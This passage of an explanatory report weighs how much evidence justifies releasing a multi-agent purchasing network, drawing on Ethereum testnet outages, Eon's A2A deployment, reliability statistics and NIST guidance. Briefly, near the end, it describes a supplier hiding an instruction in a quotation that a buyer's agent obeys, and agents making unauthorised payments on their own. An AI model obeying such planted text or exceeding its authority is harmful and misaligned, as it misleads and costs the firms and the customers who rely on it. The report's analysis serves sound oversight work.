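No single party could halt or repair Holesky. Developers published corrected clients, but each operator had to install them. Validators that had voted for the wrong branch could not simply switch, because their software blocked votes for conflicting branches. It did so to protect them from slashing, a penalty in which Ethereum takes part of a validator's deposit for casting such votes. Blockworks' *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet* describes a plan for many validators to accept the penalty together. Deposits on a test network are worthless, but on the live network these validators would have lost real money. After several days of work, participation had climbed only to 53%.

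Sepolia recovered in about six and a half hours. Its fault was milder, and the Ethereum Foundation says a fix was much quicker to coordinate because only approved validators can take part.

In the purchasing network, any firm can stop its own agents immediately, but that protects only its own orders. A registry could stop listing suppliers, and a model provider could cut off a fifth of the agents, but relying on either would bring back central control. The firms could instead agree on a pause rule before the first real order. For example, every agent could stop making and accepting new awards once 14 of the 40 firms have signed a halt notice. If up to 13 firms are dishonest, they can't trigger the pause without at least one honest firm's signature, while the honest firms, numbering at least 27, can trigger it on their own.

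A pause should let confirmed jobs finish, or suppliers will be left holding goods that nobody collects. Firms should also rehearse the pause during the private trial and measure how long the last agent takes to stop, because the full network starts 167 jobs a minute. A capped release can also have an expiry date. For example, if the new version stops working after 30 days unless each firm renews it, the trial will end even if nobody is monitoring it.

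### Where agents differ from Ethereum clients

Running several independent language models detects fewer mistakes than running several independent Ethereum clients. Clients that process the same block correctly must reach the same result, so a disagreement proves that at least one is wrong. Language models may write different but equally acceptable bids, or agree because they misread an order in the same way.

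Shadow runs are also less informative for agent protocols. A shadow fork could process users' transactions because the users had already written them. But an agent's next message depends on the last reply it received, so copied traffic soon stops matching what the new software would have received in live use.

Ethereum's operators also choose when to install a new client, but a model provider can change a model without any of the 40 firms releasing new software. The results of every earlier stage may then no longer apply. The firms can repeat a fixed set of orders each day to catch such changes.

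Finally, Ethereum has a built-in warning that everyone can see, because the network stops finalising blocks when too few validators agree. But if 2,000 suppliers misread "pairs" on the same morning, the purchasing network will report thousands of completed jobs, and the first warning may be a customer's complaint. A capped release therefore has to last long enough for deliveries to arrive and for buyers to check them. If delivery takes two weeks, a one-week trial will end before buyers can check any of its orders.

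### Eon's deployment of A2A

Detailed accounts of live A2A systems are rare. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Rachel Neriya Schifter, Agentic AI Foundation, August 2026) describes a system at Eon, a cloud data company. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a firm's cloud systems, customers and support cases. A main agent passes each question to one of about twenty specialist agents, which run in the same program and need no network protocol.

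Three kinds of specialist had to run elsewhere. The first held sensitive credentials that Buzz should not have. The second managed the definitions of business terms and followed its own release schedule. The third was any agent that Eon's customers might build themselves, with code that Eon would never see. Eon could have written a private interface for each of the first two, but it needed a shared protocol to connect to its customers' agents.

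The agent card proved the most useful part of A2A. A customer's administrator enters an address and credentials, Buzz reads the skills on the card, and the next question can go to the new agent. Eon had to add a switch to control whether the main agent can choose the new agent unasked or use it only when a user names it. Eon also added a check on every address a customer supplies, to stop an attacker from directing Buzz to internal systems.

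A2A gave Eon no standard way to tell the remote agent who was asking. The right answer can depend on the user, because teams can define "active customer" differently and the remote agent should look up only what that person may see. Eon therefore put the user's identity into the identifier that groups the messages of a conversation. This works because Eon controls both ends. Version 1.0 of A2A advises clients not to supply their own identifier unless they know how the server will process it, and a buyer in the purchasing network wouldn't know how 39 other firms' servers do so.

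The biggest gap was provenance, a record of where an answer came from. An answer such as "tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" doesn't let a colleague check which data and definitions the number is based on. Eon wrote an extension to A2A that sends this information with the answer. Three more problems appeared in production, but Eon would choose A2A again.

A conformance test would have missed both gaps, because Eon's agents could follow the specification and still lack both kinds of information. Firms in the purchasing network could look for similar gaps in a private trial by asking the same question on behalf of two employees with different permissions and checking that the answers differ as they should. They could then give an answer to a third person and see whether that person can verify it.

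Buzz is still a poor guide to an open market. Eon's main agent assigns the work, so the system is not decentralised. The account gives no failure rates, and the system was still on version 0.3 of the protocol.

### How many participants stand behind the counts

Open networks in which anyone can register an agent appear to offer experience on a much larger scale. Studies from 2026 show how far their headline numbers shrink on closer inspection:

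| Network | Headline count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, a social network for agents | 1.5 million registered agents | About 185,000 that posted or commented, and about 17,000 human owners of all registered agents |
| ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains | 173,473 registered agents | About 12,200 with a valid description and a declared service |
| x402 payments on the blockchain Base | 136.7 million payments | About 20.5 million that were neither fictitious nor between linked wallets |

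The figure of 17,000 Moltbook owners comes from the security firm Wiz, which found the site's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports an average of 88 agents per owner, no limit on registrations and no check that an "agent" was an AI rather than a person. The count of active accounts comes from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes more than two million registered agents with no human users involved, whereas *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns that some posts may come from people or simple bots. Given Wiz's findings, only the second description is safe to rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* also gives 17,000 owners, but it cites Wiz for the figure, so it is not independent evidence.

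In the ERC-8004 registries, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found a valid description and a declared service for 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, though a declared service may still not work. Counting wallets is also an unreliable way to count owners. Two template texts accounted for 85% of the usable descriptions on BNB Smart Chain, so many of its agents may come from the same few platforms, even though the top 1% of wallets held only 12.1% of agents there, compared with 58.5% on Ethereum.

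Later totals can't be compared with the earlier study's to calculate a growth rate, because the two studies must have counted differently. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains in August. But they counted 29,172 on Ethereum, fewer than the 32,343 that the earlier study had found in May. They also counted 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, compared with 29,444 in May, although the registry never deletes a rating.

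x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay for a service with digital dollars. Over 30 days, Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments on Base, averaging 5.5 cents, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. These are wallet addresses, and one operator can own many.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced the money entering and leaving each wallet over an earlier period of 280 days to try to find out which wallets belong together. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. In another 64%, payer and recipient belonged to the same group of linked wallets, for instance because a single source had funded them. Such links don't prove fraud, because a company that manages wallets for its customers can produce the same pattern. The remaining 15% reached a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify.

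The payments were worth $44.1 million. At most $20.3 million of this could be independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably went to a service listed in the main public catalogue. Inflating the number of payments is cheap. Ling and colleagues calculate that repeating all 136.7 million would cost about $355,600 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and the companies that relay payments cover those fees.

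None of these studies establishes how many independent parties took part. For a test of the purchasing network, that number matters more than the number of agents, because 10,000 agents with one owner can't show how competing firms behave. A report on a live network should state how many owners were active, what share of jobs crossed from one owner to another, and how much of the traffic came from the few largest owners.

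### Reading reports of live use

Published results also come from a biased sample. Suppose half of all deployments fail, and firms publish 80% of their successes but only 10% of their failures. Readers would then see a success rate of 89%.

In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) reviewed agent projects at banks, utilities and manufacturers and noted that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. In one of these projects, DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. The system is large, but one organisation controls it and staff check its output, so it provides little evidence about agents whose owners compete.

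The Chinese trade article *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (CBINEWS, 2026) cites a Collibra survey in which 76% of companies hit serious obstacles between pilot and full production. Collibra sells software for managing data and AI, so it has a reason to publicise such problems. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run more than 150,000 agents within two years, but this isn't evidence of current use.

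Engineers describe failures, but often without numbers. A talk at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe (2026) covered a large regulated deployment that used both MCP and A2A. Its abstract lists agents that lost track of a task partway through a chain, limits on delegated authority that failed, and faults that appeared only under real load. Testers can test for each of these, but can't tell from the abstract how common they are.

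Ethereum's record is better partly because anyone can count missed blocks, so a client team can't hide an outage. Private orders between firms leave no public record. Before the capped release, the 40 firms could agree to publish monthly counts of jobs, late jobs, double orders and halts, whatever the results. It would then be harder for them to choose only favourable figures later, and firms outside the network could learn from the results.

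### Who carries the risk

Supporters of early release argue that a standard matures only through use. Protocol maintainers meeting in Amsterdam concluded, among other things, that standards should be built on working implementations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*. Eon's experience supports this, because the need to pass on a user's identity became clear when real users with different permissions asked questions. Ethereum's 2023 and 2025 failures likewise involved conditions that the earlier stages had not produced.

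Opponents object that an open release can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. Moltbook exposed about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained passwords to other companies' services. Its users had chosen to join, but they had reason to think other people couldn't read their private messages. In the purchasing network, a hospital that buys beds from one of the 40 firms might receive them late because of a protocol it has never heard of.

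Some faults will remain until real use, as the first argument shows, but that does not justify making outsiders bear the losses. In Ethereum's December 2025 outage, the validators who lost rewards had chosen to run the software. The purchasing network can come closer to this by limiting early orders to goods that buyers can return, keeping urgent supplies out of the trial, and requiring the firms to compensate anyone who suffers a loss. It should also tell customers when an experimental system handles their orders and let them ask for the old one.

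These limits can't remove all the risk, because a failure that first appears with 10,000 agents will happen during the wider release, after the caps are lifted. The firms should therefore keep the pause rule, the monthly figures and the promise of compensation in force until the network has run at full size for some time, including its busiest season.

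## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

An assurance case takes proofs, benchmark scores, simulations, fault logs and live records, which don't combine into a single score, and arranges them into an argument. The argument consists of a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, and the findings that would defeat the claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) begins with explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

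### A case for one claim

For the purchasing network's most important safety claim, a case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No buyer confirms one job to two suppliers |
| Evidence | A model check that allows any choice of bidder, crash tests after each step of an award, and 144,000 clean jobs in the capped release |
| Assumptions | Every buyer sends confirmations through the checked code, its record survives a crash, and each job keeps one identifier |
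| Possible defeaters | A firm lets its model send confirmations directly, an engineer restores an old backup of the record, or an agent rewords an order and gives it a new identifier |

The firms can test the backup problem by restoring an old record halfway through a job and watching whether the buyer confirms it again. They can't inspect one another's private code, so they may have to narrow the claim to buyers that use the shared confirmation code. The reworded order is harder to deal with, because neither the model check, which takes identifiers as given, nor the live log, which records two separate jobs, would reveal the mistake. Someone has to compare orders with what the buyer needed, and until then the case should list this as an open doubt.

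Other kinds of claim need other evidence:

| Kind of claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: no job goes to two suppliers | A proof or model check that covers every choice a language model could make, plus crash tests of the real code | Months of ordinary traffic in which the dangerous timing may never occur |
| Capacity: 99% of jobs end within two minutes | Repeated runs at the full claimed load, including stalls and slow providers | Average delays among 100 agents, or a curve fitted to a few small groups |
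| Compatibility: any buyer can trade with any supplier | Tests of each pairing in both directions, with files and streams as well as text | Separate conformance results, or tests between agents that share a library |
| Group behaviour: agents read prices the same way | Many runs at several sizes, up to the planned one, with the planned mix of models | Tests of single agents, or one large run |
| Resistance to dishonesty: 13 lying firms can't change a decision | Attacks by people who know the defences, and a mathematical bound whose conditions hold | A clean record among honest users, or faults injected at random |

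### Counting clean jobs

Suppose each job has the same chance p of a serious failure, such as a double order, and jobs fail independently. The chance that n jobs all go well is (1−p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n jobs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

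The full network handles 240,000 jobs a day, so an average of at most one serious failure a day means a failure rate of at most 1 in 240,000. Showing this takes 3 × 240,000 = 720,000 jobs without a serious failure, which is three days at full traffic or 150 days in a capped release with 2% of the traffic. If one job did fail, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of jobs run, and the firms would need about 1.14 million jobs.

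For failures of the whole network, such as a retry storm that stops all trading, each day is one trial. After 30 days without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3/30, or 10% a day, which is one shutdown every ten days. Showing that shutdowns happen no more than once a year would take 1,095 days, or three years, without one.

A job counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the firms' checks catch 80% of serious failures, the number of apparently clean jobs needed rises from 720,000 to 900,000, because the calculation covers only failures the checks can catch.

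### Jobs that fail together

Jobs in one network share model providers, registries and software libraries, so they don't fail independently. Suppose every serious failure has a shared cause, such as an ambiguous product description, that spoils 240 jobs on the same day. Three clean days, with 720,000 clean jobs, would only rule out such events happening more than about once a day, which would be 240 failed jobs a day. For failures to average no more than one job a day, the events would have to occur at most once in 240 days, and showing that would take 720 clean days.

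The tester should count evidence in the unit in which each kind of failure occurs. This may be the job for a mistake by a single agent, and it is the day for a provider's outage.

When one of the five model families is updated, part of the count has to restart. An agent from that family is the buyer or the winning supplier in 36% of jobs, and these need testing again. Earlier results still apply to most of the other 64%, and to ordinary code that the update didn't touch. Showing a rate of 1 in 240,000 again for the affected jobs would take 720,000 new jobs, or just over eight days at full traffic. If each family changed every six weeks and the updates were evenly spaced, one would arrive about every eight days, so the count would almost never be complete. Tests of group behaviour have to restart completely, because a change to one family can alter what the whole population settles on.

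A repair also restarts the count of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair by testing is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

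### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Some claims would take longer to test than anyone can wait. Littlewood and Strigini considered a tester who has no prior opinion about a program. After t hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another s hours without one is t/(t+s), so the program has an even chance of lasting another t hours. By the same formula, after 30 days without a shutdown, the purchasing network has an even chance of one in the next 30.

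Rules for civil aircraft require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This limit is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But a tester who wanted even odds of a billion trouble-free hours would first have to observe a billion trouble-free hours, which takes about 114,000 years.

Testing many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten the test enough to demonstrate very high reliability. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. The purchasing network doesn't get even that speedup from its size, because its 10,000 agents together make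 up only one copy of the network.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Another idea is to have three versions of a program vote, so that the system fails only when two are wrong together. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, joint failures occur about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli suppose that the real joint failure rate is one in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, leaving the tester with an estimated rate more than 300 times too low. They treat a year without joint failures as showing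 that the rate is below 1 in 8,760 hours, but a system with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the year without one. The rule of three gives the weaker limit of 3 in 8,760 hours.

These arguments apply to shutdowns and to rare mistakes that could ruin a firm. Claims about single jobs in the purchasing network can still be tested, since running 720,000 jobs is feasible. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can reach very low failure rates when a system receives few inputs and a test runs much faster than real use. Rule-based stand-ins might get through a simulated day in an hour, so ten machines could run 1,095 simulated days in under five days of real time. But this would show only that the simulated network rarely shuts down. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computers have made very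 long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging each answer then matter more.

How much reliability a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. Littlewood and Strigini correct readers who thought they had claimed that no one can demonstrate a failure rate below a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They also disagree with engineers who conclude that quantifying software reliability is so difficult that it is a waste of effort, and with those who cite the difficulty to defend certification without numbers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one.

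### Relying on design, limits and reversals

A good design can provide evidence that testing can't. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts, where a proof is most likely to cover everything that matters. The purchasing network's confirmation code is one such part.

A proof still leaves doubt, because it may contain a mistake or describe the real system wrongly. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating this doubt formally. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the confirmation code never fails. If they are wrong, it could fail every time, so the proof alone cannot justify claiming an expected failure rate below 1%.

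Testing and proof are much stronger together. After 720,000 clean jobs, a fault that causes frequent failures is very unlikely, and one that almost never causes a failure does little harm. The worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in 720,000 jobs, which would have a 37% chance of escaping the test. If jobs are independent and the code stays the same, the expected failure rate is then at most about 0.01 × 0.37 ÷ 720,000, or one in 200 million. This result depends heavily on the 99% confidence in the proof, which is hard to justify. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

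A developer's past successes are weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier systems met their targets, a person with no other information should put the probability that the next one will at (n+1)/(n+2). After five successes out of five, that probability is 86%, even if the new system closely resembles the old ones.

The firms can also reduce the reliability they need by limiting the harm a failure can do. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors had to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built, so a plant needed other protection. In the purchasing network, a payment service could refuse any order above $500, whatever the agents had agreed. The limit works only if the agents can't change it or split a large order into many small ones.

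The standard is also lower when actions can be reversed. Suppose buyers can cancel any order within a day, and their staff catch 99% of wrong orders in that time. The agents may then make one wrong order in 2,400 jobs, because staff will miss only one wrong order in every 240,000 jobs. To show this, the agents must complete 7,200 jobs without a wrong order, and staff must catch all of 300 planted mistakes. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%. The planted mistakes must be as hard to spot as real ones, and staff mustn't know that a test is under way.

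### Going beyond the tested size

According to Littlewood and Strigini, software fails because of particular combinations of events, not because of too much of some measurable strain. Engineers can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and be fairly sure that it will hold less, but a similar test of software doesn't provide that assurance. A network that works with 3,000 agents may therefore fail with 4,000. No test removes this risk, but the firms can add agents in small steps.

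One working rule for the purchasing network, based on judgement and not on any standard, has three conditions:

1. Test at least five sizes, each about three times the last, such as 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 agents, with at least ten newly drawn networks at each size.
2. Write down a forecast before testing each of the two largest sizes, and go further only if both forecasts were right.
3. Grow to no more than about three times the largest tested size, measure again, and then decide on the next step.

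Limiting each step to three times as many agents leaves room for load that grows faster than the network. If work on a shared server grows with the square of the number of agents, tripling the agents creates nine times the work, so the server should use no more than a ninth of its capacity before the step. Before a tenfold step, it should use no more than a hundredth. The earlier extension of the benchmark curve from 32 agents to 10,000 was a step of more than three hundredfold.

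Any of these signs should stop the growth until someone has explained it:

- A result falls outside its forecast range.
- The slowest replies lengthen faster than the average reply.
- Results differ more from run to run than they did at the previous size.
- The network takes longer to recover from the same stall.
- Staff have to rescue a growing share of jobs.

The rule suits delays, queues and costs, which usually change gradually enough to give some warning, but not group behaviour, where a preference can reverse at some threshold without warning. For claims about group behaviour, the firms should run simulated agents at the full planned size before real agents reach that size.

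Each step should also change only the size. If ten new firms bring their own software during the same step, a failure could come from the larger size or from the new software. The existing firms can admit the new ones first, repeat the compatibility tests, and then increase the size.

### Meetings and payments

A network that books meetings needs much less evidence than one that moves money. Suppose that users of either would accept an average loss of ten cents a job:

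| | Meeting bookings | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of a serious mistake | $20 of wasted time | $5,000 that nobody can recover |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Clean, independent jobs needed | 600 | 150,000 |
| Evidence about the confirmation code | Ordinary tests | A model check or proof, plus crash tests |
| Tests of dishonest conduct | A few false invitations | Paid attacks by outsiders, including colluding firms |
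| After a model update | Repeat a sample of bookings | Lower the spending limit until enough new jobs have gone well |

An average does not show the worst case. If all 2,000 agents on one model made the same mistake once, the total loss would be $40,000 for bookings and $10 million for payments. A firm might survive the first loss but not the second, so payments need a limit on total losses as well as a low failure rate. Whether a task is labelled a booking or a payment is also a poor guide to how much harm a failure could do, since a missed hospital appointment can do more harm than a misdirected payment.

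Testers can estimate a failure rate, but they can't decide for others whether it is acceptable. Reid and colleagues explain that the international risk standard ISO 31000 separates analysing a risk, which means measuring how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, from evaluating it, which means deciding whether it needs treatment. Inside one company, managers can make that decision. The 40 firms in the purchasing network would have to agree on the acceptable rates before the trial, because a firm that profits from an early launch will find it easy to call a disappointing result good enough.

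### What standards bodies and governments ask for

Older safety standards often prescribe good practice without requiring proof of a failure rate. A 1992 draft of the aviation guideline DO-178B, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, set no numerical limit for software errors because the available methods couldn't support one with enough confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that the standard's users did not agree on what reliability its recommended practices achieve. Ashmore warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risks they could have measured.

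In the United States, most official work on agents comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and most of it is voluntary or unfinished. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked which threats are unique to multi-agent systems, how developers should update agents, how well agents' unwanted actions can be undone, and how to manage interactions with other parties' agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that ordinary security practices need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

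NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) supports industry-led standards, interoperable open protocols, and research on agent identity. Its guidelines are voluntary. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the agency's general security controls to several uses of AI, including multi-agent systems. (An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) By late October, the project had published a concept paper describing each of these uses and an outline of the controls for predictive AI, but its page listed no draft for multi-agent systems. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to counter them, with comments open until 18 December.

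The most specific advice is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, though they may also suit firms that deploy them. The agencies advise such organisations to:

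- restrict agents to intended channels of communication
- build ways to block or stop agents quickly
- decide in advance how to score the severity of an incident
- hold drills
- verify containment before letting agents resume
- report incidents to affected parties and the government.

The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes some of the risks to the purchasing network. It covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment on its own. If a dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a quotation and a buyer's agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident. Firms that use the definition in their monthly reports should therefore count successful attacks separately.

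Responsibility for incidents is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work. In the purchasing network, one wrong order can involve a buyer, a supplier and two model providers, each with only part of the record. Before the first real order, the firms should agree in their contracts who investigates, which logs each party must keep, and who may declare that the evidence no longer supports a claim.
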